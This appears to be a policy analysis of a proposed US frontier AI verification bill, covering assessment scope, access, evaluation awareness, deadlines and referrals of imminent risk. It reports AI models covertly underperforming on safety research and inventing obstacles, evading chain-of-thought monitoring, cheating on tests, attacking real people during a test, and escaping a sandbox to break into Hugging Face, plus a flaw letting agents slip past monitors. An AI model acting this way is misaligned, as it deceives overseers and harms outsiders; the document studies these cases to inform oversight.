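| Power to stop use in an emergency | Yes, by order of the Secretary of Commerce |
| Compulsory incident reports | Yes |
| Confidential channel for individuals | Yes, but not at a separate agency |
| Limited immunity for people who report their own mistakes | No |
| Protection from dismissal for whistleblowers | No |
| Independent investigator with subpoena power | No |

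In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security founded the Cyber Safety Review Board, a version of the NTSB for cyberattacks, under an executive order. The board produced a detailed account of a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. But it had no subpoena power, and the department disbanded it in January 2025 while it was investigating the hacking of American telephone companies. A statute should set out the powers and duties of an equivalent board for AI, so that a department couldn't abolish it by memo.

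### How far aircraft resemble AI models

The FAA has far more time and experience than a verifier would. It certified the first 737 in 1967 and took about five years to certify the MAX, a revision of that design. AI developers release new models several times a year, so a six-month report could describe a model that the developer has already replaced.

Aircraft failures are also better understood than those of AI models. Engineers can measure how often a sensor breaks and how much load a wing can bear, and a part behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. A model's behaviour emerges from training, can change with the wording of a request, and may be different if the model recognises a test. Verifiers would have no equivalent of the FAA's standard tests, which have agreed pass marks for many parts, or of the more than ten million flights a year by American airlines that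 reveal what the tests missed.

But MCAS was one of the parts of the MAX most like an AI system. It was new software in an existing product, and Boeing misjudged how people would respond to it. Boeing also failed to repeat its safety analysis after making MCAS more powerful in 2016. A developer makes a similar change when it lets a model run code or control other software, even if the model stays the same. The Under Secretary's regulations should therefore require a new assessment whenever a developer substantially expands what a model is allowed to do, without waiting for the next six-month report.

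## Carrying out an assessment, from access to the published report

Before testing starts, a verifier must know what it may examine, whom it may question and how it must protect the developer's secrets. The FRONTIER Act would set many of these terms by law. Evaluators who work inside AI companies today have to negotiate them, and those negotiations show where developers are most likely to resist.

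### Setting the scope

Testing only the model can miss serious dangers. A company might use a model internally for months before releasing it, or keep the weights on poorly protected servers. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its software, computing hardware and the way it makes safety decisions. Their audit covers deliberate misuse of AI systems, unintended behaviour by the systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. The auditor checks the company's claims about each risk and compares its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. A verifier under the bill could leave out social harms, which mostly fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk, but would need to cover the rest.

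Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, would start with the company's own use of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The evaluator would examine:

- monitoring: whether the company's software watches the agents' important actions, and whether anyone reviews the alarms it raises
- permissions: which systems the agents can reach, and whether they can get around the restrictions
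- alignment: whether models deceive people or cheat at their tasks, during training or afterwards

The bill's definition of an assessment covers internal use, so a developer couldn't exclude these subjects. A voluntary evaluator has no such guarantee. When OpenAI agreed in November to let METR assess it, the company acknowledged in a footnote that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

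### Levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion even when one has strong evidence and the other has little more than the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Standing in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Best current practice |
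| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Risks across the company, with still fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | As above, and that the company has not deceived the auditor in any significant way | Not yet feasible |

Since January, evaluators have begun to work on site, which brings them closer to AAL-2, but only on a few subjects at a time. The bill's right of access would probably let a verifier reach AAL-2 for the whole company, but the verifier still couldn't rule out deception, because a developer could hide records it doesn't know exist. The bill doesn't require a report to state its level of assurance, but the Under Secretary could add that requirement by regulation.

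### Access to systems and records

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models over a remote connection. METR (2026) describes one such review in June. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version with fewer safeguards, along with written answers about key safety claims. OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

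A remote evaluator can't easily see how a company uses its models. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found that changing one setting made the software misclassify the agents' activity, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR thought the flaw would be very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

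Verifiers need enough time on site. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then extended this to six. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The three researchers had more records than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

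Developers have good reason to want security rules, since a leak could help a competitor or someone planning an attack. Other industries protect sensitive information without keeping inspectors out. Banks, for example, must give European Central Bank inspectors a lockable office and read-only access to their systems. For AI evaluations, Charnock and colleagues suggest company laptops, supervised workspaces and checks on what evaluators take away.

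Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a developer may forbid the outside auditor who checks its compliance each year to take notes or to copy or remove records, but the developer's security rules for an outside verifier must be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. A ban on notes would be hard to defend under that test if having the verifier take notes on a locked company laptop would protect the secrets equally well. The developer also could not reasonably forbid the verifier to retain the supporting materials that the bill requires it to keep.

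However, unlike the auditor's rule, the narrower rule doesn't mention national security or public safety. A test result that would help someone make a weapon isn't necessarily a trade secret. Congress should let developers protect that information too, but still require any restriction to be narrow.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise. The White House accord later that month included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic acknowledges nobody has settled the standards for access and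 reporting.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research will investigate whether models secretly work against their developers.

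Apollo Research's part is the best documented. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months at OpenAI. The team will examine whether training rewards a model for undermining its controls, whether tests can provoke it to do so, whether it has done so during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such behavior. Studying all four is valuable because a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently when the company uses it internally.

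OpenAI controls which employees the assessors can speak to. If someone who is not on an approved list approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, also objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

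Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule keeps office rumours out of the reports, but it lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of an embarrassing fact. According to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may then disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Thezvi welcomed the programme and its choice of assessors but concluded that the programme falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

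The bill would give a verifier a stronger position by requiring a developer to provide timely access to any personnel "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. A developer that limited access to a short list of approved employees could therefore break the law. But the bill doesn't guarantee private interviews, and employees may say little if a manager is in the room.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Employees also need to know that they can answer an evaluator's questions without losing their jobs. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company told CNBC that the three had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Korbak and Balesni believed that OpenAI dismissed them for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was committed to bringing in outside assessors.

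Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can have a legitimate reason to contact an evaluator and still share a document improperly. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened without seeing the messages and the policies.

The effect on other employees is the same whoever is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Since the bill doesn't protect whistleblowers, Congress could require each developer to give employees a secure channel to its verifier, and forbid developers to punish anyone who uses it in good faith. Employees would then know how to share sensitive information without breaking a rule.

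### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

A verifier can test a model thoroughly and still mislead readers if the developer then uses a different model or changes the tested one, for example by training it further, giving it new instructions, connecting it to new tools or removing a slow filter. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to expire when those conditions change.

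One proposal is to register a fingerprint of each model's weights. A standard program, called a hash function, turns the file of weights into a short string of characters, which serves as the fingerprint. If anyone changes even one weight, the string changes. The verifier would put the fingerprint of the model it tested in its report, and the developer would register the fingerprint of every model it put into use. If a registered fingerprint didn't match the one in the report, officials would know that the verifier hadn't tested exactly that model.

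A mismatch can have an innocent cause, because compressing a model to make it cheaper to run also changes the fingerprint. A match covers only the weights, so the register should also record the instructions, tools and filters around them. A dishonest developer could register one model and run another, so the verifier would need to compute fingerprints on the developer's working servers without notice.

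The bill has no such register. The Under Secretary could make verifiers include fingerprints in their reports, using the power to set minimum requirements for assessments. Making developers register every model would probably need an amendment.

### Testing a model that suspects a test

A verifier wants to know how a model behaves in ordinary use, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. The LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 mentioned suspecting that it was being tested, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI more recently reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

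These suspicions greatly weaken the evidence from good behaviour. Suppose a verifier runs 1,000 tests and the model never misbehaves. If the tests resembled ordinary use, the verifier could be 95% confident that the model misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. But if the model suspected a test in 900 of them, only 100 remain, and the limit rises to about 3%. Even 3% is optimistic, because the model may suspect a test without writing it down, and the remaining 100 tests may be the easiest ones.

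The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that neither of two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it couldn't rule out that they behaved differently because they recognised the evaluation. Apollo Research saw so much suspicion of being tested in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

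During an AISI cybersecurity test in July, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks it is in a simulation. A developer therefore shouldn't be able to dismiss a bad result for that reason alone.

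Verifiers can look for evidence that doesn't depend on fooling the model, such as records of its ordinary work inside the company, which Apollo plans to examine at OpenAI. Apollo also wants access to models' internal workings (Apollo Research, 2026), which lets evaluators look for suspicions a model hasn't written down and alter its internal activity to see how its behaviour changes. Evaluators usually can't do either with only remote access to a finished product.

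Reading a model's chain of thought also helps, but evaluators can't rely on it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected. thezvi notes that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that embedded evaluators or an independent verification organisation audit developers on monitorability, because most current evidence comes from the developers' own tests.

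### When a model does less than it can

In November, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling the people who had assigned it. Researchers had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. To measure the effect, they gave it pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation. One version presented the work as safety research and the other as research to make AI more capable.

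The model completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking list in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports what happened when OpenAI removed some of the results from the comparison:

| Results removed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
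| None | 6 percentage points |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those where the model's reasoning mentioned secretly withholding help | 4.7 |
| Also those with any ethical doubt in the reasoning | 0.75 |

The gap almost disappeared only in the last step, which suggests that ethical doubts were involved even when the model didn't write down a decision to hold back. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically obstructing safety research, and considered excessive caution the simplest explanation. Telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger. But OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment, according to the company's report, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The newsletter Transformer reported that OpenAI had already acknowledged in its system card, the safety document it published with the model, that it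 would probably fail to catch deliberate, hidden underperformance.

A model that holds back on a dangerous task looks less capable than it is, so a verifier may conclude that weaker safeguards are enough. A verifier that uses AI agents to write tests or read records may also get poor work from them without realising it. One OpenAI researcher used Astra to study sabotage by models and made no progress for days, then progressed quickly after switching to another model. A verifier should therefore repeat important work with a different developer's model and have people check a sample.

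Models can also look more capable than they are by exploiting flaws in a test instead of solving the problem. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. The verifier therefore needs to examine how the model reached its answers as well as count the correct ones.

### From findings to the developer's response

The verifier sets the frequency of its reports according to the risk, but it must deliver one at least every six months. Suppose a developer receives its first report on 1 August 2029. The bill then sets these deadlines:

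| Latest date | What happens | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2029 | The verifier submits its report | Under Secretary and developer, at the same time |
| 15 August | The developer describes what it has done or will do about the recommendations | Verifier |
| 22 August | The verifier gives its opinion on whether that response is adequate | Developer |
| 31 August | The developer submits a post-assessment report with the main findings and the verifier's opinion | Under Secretary |
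| 31 August | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the verifier's report | Public |
| 1 February 2030 | The verifier submits its next report | Under Secretary and developer |

Sending the first report to the developer and the government at the same time prevents the developer from persuading the verifier to soften the findings before the government sees them. But it leaves no formal step for correcting mistakes. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. The regulations could let a verifier show the developer the report's factual descriptions a few days early, provided the verifier keeps the original draft and a record of every change.

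The developer has fourteen days to describe what it intends to do, but the bill sets no date for finishing repairs to the model. If the developer promised to replace a weak filter "in due course", the verifier could judge that inadequate on 22 August, and the Under Secretary would learn of the judgement by 31 August. The Under Secretary could then order another assessment to check on progress. Requiring a completion date in every response would be simpler.

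### When an earlier conclusion no longer holds

A verifier must submit a supplemental report within seven days if it determines that its earlier approval is no longer valid, its recommended corrections are no longer enough, or the developer's earlier statements are inaccurate or misleading. It must base this determination on new information, new capabilities or changes to the model.

Suppose the verifier accepted a filter in August and determines on 1 October that a new technique defeats it. The verifier must report this to the developer and the Under Secretary by 8 October. If it reports that day, the developer must respond by 15 October, the verifier must give its opinion by 22 October, and the developer must send the response and the opinion to the Under Secretary by 29 October. The supplemental report must also assess whether the weakness threatens an imminent catastrophe, for which the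 bill has a separate duty to refer within 72 hours.

The seven days begin when the verifier makes its determination, so a verifier that wanted to please its client could keep running tests for a month after first seeing evidence and still report on time. The regulations should require each supplemental report to give the date of the first warning sign, so that officials can ask about a long delay.

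### Publication and redactions

The public version of the August report may omit information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, the developer's means of preventing risk, public safety, national security or personal privacy. Each omission must be reasonably necessary, and the public version must describe and justify it. The exception for means of preventing risk could allow large omissions, because most of a verifier's findings concern those safeguards. For example, a developer could withhold how its filter works, but should struggle to justify removing a finding that the filter is inadequate.

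The Under Secretary, the Attorney General or an opted-in state attorney general can challenge a redaction as too broad, but the verifier and members of the public can't. The Under Secretary must decide within 30 days of a request and may read the full report in private. The federal officials can obtain the full report on request, but the bill doesn't make clear whether state attorneys general would receive it or only the redacted copy.

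Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators tell readers whether redactions materially affect the conclusions. Apollo negotiated this right with OpenAI, which also agreed not to request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. The bill should give verifiers the same right, since their confidentiality agreements might otherwise stop them from objecting in public.

The bill requires publication of the regular assessment report, but not of the verifier's opinion on the developer's response or of any supplemental report. The August report, with its conclusion that a filter was adequate, could therefore stay on the company's website after the verifier withdrew that conclusion in October. Freedom-of-information requests wouldn't help readers learn of the withdrawal, because the bill exempts reports that the Under Secretary receives. Developers should have to publish a notice whenever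 a verifier withdraws a conclusion. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before publication. A brief delay would be reasonable if the details could help an attacker.

### How a failed assessment looks in the record

The bill requires a verifier to describe any material limit on its scope, access or information. An official can check that description, the verifier's approved plan and its working papers for signs of trouble.

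| What went wrong | Sign in the record | What an official could do |
|---|---|---|
| The scope was too narrow | The report covers released models but no internal ones | Compare it with the bill's definition and the verifier's plan |
| Access came too late | The verifier asked for logs in January and received them in May | Ask the developer to justify the delay |
| Security rules obstructed the work | The working papers contain conclusions but little evidence | Ask whether a less restrictive rule would have protected the same secrets |
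| The verifier tested a different model | The fingerprints or software settings don't match | Order tests of the model in use |

The second sign would be visible only if someone recorded the dates of requests and replies. The bill requires "timely" access but doesn't define it or make the verifier record when it asked for something. If a developer took four months to supply logs in a six-month cycle, the verifier would have two months to study them and might report only that time was limited. The dates would show who caused the delay.

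A report may mention no limits because the developer cooperated fully, but also because the verifier asked for little or kept quiet to avoid offending its client. The list of requests would help distinguish these cases too, by showing whether the verifier asked for internal messages, unreleased models or private interviews that the developer could have refused.

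## Deciding that a risk is imminent and referring it

A verifier sends its ordinary reports to the Under Secretary, who can order another assessment but can't fine a developer or halt a model. A referral goes to officials who can take those steps or ask a court to. The U.S. House bill allows a verifier to refer a developer's violation to the Attorney General and requires it to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce.

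### Violations and dangers

A developer can face a referral for a violation, such as refusing to hand over records or lying in the summary it sends to the Under Secretary. It can also face one without having broken any rule, because a referral about an imminent danger concerns what a model might do.

The power to refer violations covers only section 5, which contains the rules on verifiers. It doesn't cover the duties to follow the published framework and to report critical safety incidents, which are in section 4. Declining to follow a verifier's recommendation isn't a violation either, because the developer only has to describe its response and can truthfully answer that it will do nothing.

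| What the verifier finds | Referral under the bill |
|---|---|
| The developer withholds test records | Optional, to the Attorney General and all opted-in state attorneys general |
| The developer breaks its own framework | None expressly allowed |
| The developer won't fix a serious weakness that isn't yet an imminent danger | None expressly allowed |
| A model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Compulsory, to the Secretary within 72 hours |

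The verifier can still describe the problems in the middle two rows in its reports, and the Under Secretary could pass them on. Congress could close the gap for broken frameworks by letting verifiers refer any violation of the Act.

A verifier that refers a violation apparently can't choose which prosecutor to tell, since the bill names the Attorney General "and all" opted-in state attorneys general. This stops the verifier from telling only the least active office. But it also makes a referral a drastic step, because the verifier might have to report even a minor violation, such as a client's late answer to a letter, to dozens of offices. Verifiers will therefore probably save referrals for serious violations.

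The annual compliance auditor has no power or duty to refer anything. If it found an imminent danger, the developer's confidentiality rules might even discourage it from telling the government. Congress should give the auditor the same duty to refer that a verifier has, especially since developers below the top tier have no verifier.

### From attorneys general to the Secretary

The GAAIA draft, from which the bill came, also allowed verifiers to refer violations under section 112 and required them to refer matters involving imminent catastrophic risk, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Fathom says both kinds of referral went to the US Attorney General and opted-in state attorneys general, who could then ask a court for an injunction or penalties. The sponsors' summary, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, mentions only the optional referrals.

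An attorney general usually needs a violation to sue over, and Bullock found that the draft didn't clearly make inadequate precautions a violation. An attorney general might therefore have learned that a model was about to cause a catastrophe but that its developer had broken no rule. The bill fixes this by sending the matter to the Secretary, who can issue an emergency order without proving a violation.

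The change also sends the compulsory referral to a single political appointee. Under the draft, several state attorneys general, most of them elected, would have known about the danger even if federal officials did nothing. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) described this as "cooperative federalism", in which states could receive all the non-public information from the draft's transparency, auditing and verification provisions and share enforcement with the federal government.

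The sponsors also narrowed the kind of harm that counts. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk requires the deaths or damage to come from a single incident, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the draft's definition did not. If a model carried out 200 unrelated cyberattacks that each caused $10 million of damage, the total of $2 billion could have met the draft's threshold. The same attacks wouldn't meet the bill's threshold, because no single one would come close to $1 billion.

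### Whether the states would hear of a danger

It's unclear whether state attorneys general who opt in to referrals would receive those about imminent danger. Subsection (k) of section 5 lets them opt in to "referrals pursuant to subsection (p)", which covers referrals about both violations and imminent danger. But the paragraph on imminent danger directs the verifier to notify the Secretary and mentions nobody else. Subsection (k) might therefore cover only referrals about violations, over which state attorneys general can sue.

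The broader reading fits subsection (k) better, because the drafters could have cited only the paragraph on violations. But under that reading, nobody has a clear duty to forward the referral to the states. The Under Secretary may write rules on the secure transmission of referrals and could use them to assign this duty.

States could also learn of a danger from a supplemental report. But if the verifier found the danger during its first assessment, it would have no earlier conclusion to correct, so the states might not hear about the danger until the verifier finished its regular report.

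A state that knew of the danger could warn its hospitals or power companies and press the Secretary to act. But each extra office that holds details of an unrepaired weakness could leak them. The rules should give opted-in states a short notice when the Secretary receives the referral, and keep the technical details in a file that the states can ask to inspect.

### What makes a risk imminent

The duty to refer an imminent danger applies only if the verifier finds all of the following:

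- A very large developer's frontier model doesn't achieve acceptable risk mitigation.
- That failure is what creates the danger.
- The danger is a foreseeable and material risk of harm above the bill's threshold, from one of the listed kinds of conduct.
- The risk is "present or impending".

The verifier's test for referral requires inadequate mitigation. This can exclude some real emergencies, because a dangerous model passes the benefit-against-risk standard if its benefits are large enough. The Secretary's test for an emergency order doesn't compare benefits with risks, so the Secretary could suspend a model that the verifier had no duty to refer. Congress should remove the mitigation requirement so that verifiers and officials both ask whether an imminent catastrophic risk exists.

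The last condition is the hardest to apply. The bill requires the risk to be present or impending, not the catastrophe itself. Read literally, it covers any model now in use that has a material risk of causing a catastrophe, even if the catastrophe is years away, so the word "imminent" would add almost nothing. The drafters can't have meant quite that, because a supplemental report must separately assess whether a weakness "threatens an imminent catastrophic risk".

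In *Meghrig v. KFC Western*, a 1996 case about a hazardous-waste law, the Supreme Court held that an "imminent" endangerment must be a threat that exists now, although its effects may come later. The same approach would suit AI. Thieves who steal a model's weights might need a year to build a weapon with its help, but the police may have only days to recover the files before copies spread.

A verifier can reasonably treat a risk as imminent if waiting for the ordinary process would substantially reduce the chance of preventing a catastrophe. That process allows three weeks for the developer's response and the verifier's opinion of it. The cases in this table are invented, and in each one, the model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons are inadequate.

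| Situation | Refer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The public is using the model, and a way around its filter is spreading online | Yes | Someone could exploit it before the developer responds |
| The developer plans to release the model in four months | No | It has time to repair the filter |
| The developer will publish the model's weights on Tuesday | Yes | It can't recall the copies |
| The developer has taken the model out of use for repairs | No | Nobody can use it, unless the weights have leaked |

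The probability matters as well as the timing, but the bill doesn't define a "material" risk. The Under Secretary should publish worked examples with probabilities. Otherwise, one verifier might refer a 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic while another waits until it thinks the chance is 1 in 10.

### When the 72 hours begin

The verifier must refer the matter as soon as practicable, and no more than 72 hours after "its determination". The verifier can take weeks to reach that determination and still meet the deadline, as in this invented example.

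| Date | What happens at the verifier |
|---|---|
| 1 March | A tester gets detailed help with a biological weapon from a model in public use |
| 3 March | A colleague repeats the result |
| 5 March | The lead assessor asks for more tests |
| 26 March | The tests finish, and the developer disputes how the verifier counted successes |
| 9 April | A committee determines that the risk is imminent |
| 12 April | The verifier refers the matter to the Secretary, on time |

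The Secretary learns of the danger 42 days after the first result. Some of that time may have gone into careful work, since a false alarm could interrupt a service that millions of people use. But a verifier that was protecting its client could leave the same record, so an inspector would struggle to tell the difference.

The bill has a better rule for developers, who must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has occurred. If the verifier's time limit worked the same way, it would probably have started on 3 March, when the colleague repeated the result, and ended on 6 March. People can still disagree about which facts are sufficient, but an inspector could check the answer against the test records.

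The bill also doesn't specify who makes the determination. If a verifier required approval from its whole board, one absent director could delay a referral. The regulations should give this decision to the lead assessor and require any assessor who suspects an imminent danger to tell the lead assessor within a day. They should also let an assessor who disagrees with a decision not to refer send a note to the Under Secretary.

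Subcontractors provide some protection against delay because they share the verifier's obligations. A biosecurity laboratory that determined a model posed an imminent danger would therefore probably have to refer the matter itself, even if the verifier that hired it preferred to wait. Congress should state this duty expressly, since a small laboratory might not realise it applied.

### What a referral should contain

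The bill doesn't list the contents of a referral. The Secretary has to decide quickly, and an emergency order must describe the source of the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. The verifier should supply material for all three. The example in this table is invented.

| Part of the file | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Testers got past the filter in 37 of 50 attempts; the records identify the exact model and settings |
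| Confidence | A 2% to 10% chance that someone uses the weakness to cause mass deaths within a year; the main uncertainty is how many people could carry out the laboratory work |
| Alternatives considered | The answers might be wrong or already public; two virologists checked and disagreed |
| Urgency | Instructions for getting past the filter appeared on a public forum yesterday |
| Developer's position | It accepts the test results but thinks few users could act on the answers |
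| Possible fixes | Block biology questions from new accounts today; replace the filter within ten days |

The file should include the alternatives because the Secretary will otherwise hear them first from the developer's lawyers. It should also include any test with a contrary result. If another team had failed to get past the filter in 50 attempts, an official would want to know whether it used a different method or whether the 37 successes were a fluke.

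If the verifier lists more than one fix, the Secretary has an alternative to shutting down the model. An emergency order can apply to particular users or purposes, or only while a specified safeguard is missing. A verifier knows the system well enough to suggest the narrowest restriction that would work. It should also estimate how much of the danger each restriction would remove, because an official can't easily tell how much a measure such as blocking new accounts would help.

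Waiting to complete the file could defeat the purpose of a quick referral. The verifier should send a one-page notice as soon as it reasonably believes the danger is imminent, and the rest of the file within the 72 hours. The notice should also go to the Under Secretary, who has the technical staff the Secretary will need to consult.

The bill doesn't require the verifier to tell the developer about a referral. A developer can usually switch off its model before any official can order it to, which is a strong reason to tell the developer at once. But it might delete records or pressure the verifier to withdraw the referral. The verifier should first secure copies of the evidence, then notify the Secretary and the developer at the same time.

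Two gaps in the bill could also cause trouble for a verifier that acts quickly. The exception that lets a verifier keep its licence after safeguards fail covers warnings in its reports but not in referrals. A verifier that referred a risk could therefore lose its licence if the catastrophe happened the next day, before it had filed a supplemental report. The exemption from freedom-of-information requests covers material that the Under Secretary receives, but referrals go to the Secretary. Other exemptions for trade secrets and classified information might apply, but Congress should add referrals to both the licence exception and the freedom-of-information exemption.

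### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed that the intruder was its own AI. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable unreleased model. To measure their full abilities, OpenAI had removed their usual safeguards and placed them in a test environment without internet access. They broke out, moved through OpenAI's network and got into Hugging Face, where they took the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to escape or to attack another company.

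The FRONTIER Act wasn't in force, but we can apply its test to these facts if we assume that OpenAI had a licensed verifier and that both models were above the compute threshold.

| Condition | Did the incident meet it? |
|---|---|
| Conduct of a listed kind | Yes: the models evaded OpenAI's control and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight |
| Material risk of harm above the threshold | Arguably: stolen test answers are far from a $1 billion loss, but a similar intrusion could do much more damage |
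| Inadequate mitigation | Probably for the test, because its containment failed; less clearly for the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had its safeguards |
| Present or impending risk | Yes during the intrusion; afterwards, only if it could soon happen again |

Whether the verifier should have treated the risk as imminent depends most on when it learned of the intrusion. If it had found out while the models were still inside Hugging Face's systems, it should have referred the matter immediately, because nobody could know what the models would do next. If it had found out later, it would have needed to check whether OpenAI was still running similar tests and whether the same escape route was still open. If OpenAI had stopped those tests and repaired the containment, the risk would no longer have been imminent.

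The bill therefore wouldn't clearly have required a referral. A verifier that wanted to avoid one could have argued that the models were only looking for test answers, that the harm was small and that the public version was safe. Each point has some merit, but the models had shown that they would attack an outside company to get a better score, and on the next task they might have attacked a target where the harm would be greater.

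A rough calculation with invented figures supports referring the risk while the tests were still running. If there were a 10% chance of another escape within a month, and one escape in 100 caused $10 billion of damage, the expected loss would be $10 million. Pausing the unsafeguarded tests for a month might cost $2 million. But if only one escape in 1,000 caused that much damage, the expected loss would be $1 million, less than the cost of the pause. The verifier would also have to consider that developers might test their models less thoroughly if every escape led to an emergency order. An order limited to tests without secure containment would reduce that problem and leave GPT-5.6 Sol available to the public.

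Even without a referral, the government would have heard about the incident, because OpenAI would have had to report the loss of control to the Under Secretary as a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft allowed 15 days. After receiving the report, the Under Secretary could have ordered a new assessment, but would have had no duty to alert the Secretary. If the verifier had earlier approved OpenAI's containment, it would also have had to submit a supplemental report.

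Congress could avoid this uncertainty by listing events that always require a referral. The list should include the theft of a frontier model's weights and a model operating on an outside organisation's systems without its developer's control. The verifier would then need to establish only that the event had happened, and could estimate future damage elsewhere in its file.

### Auditors who seldom report

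Company auditors have had a duty to report some crimes to the government since 1995, when Congress added section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act. The procedure has four steps:

1. An auditor that finds signs of an illegal act determines whether one is likely to have occurred. If so, it informs the company's managers and makes sure that the audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly trivial.
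2. It reports to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company hasn't taken timely and appropriate action, and that failure would justify a changed audit opinion or the auditor's resignation.
3. The company has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If the auditor doesn't receive the copy in time, it has one more business day to send its report to the SEC. Resigning doesn't remove this duty.

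The final deadlines are very short, but nothing forces the auditor to reach its conclusions quickly. Arthur Andersen did not tell Enron's audit committee of possible illegal acts until 2 November 2001, a month before the bankruptcy and after the SEC had opened an investigation.

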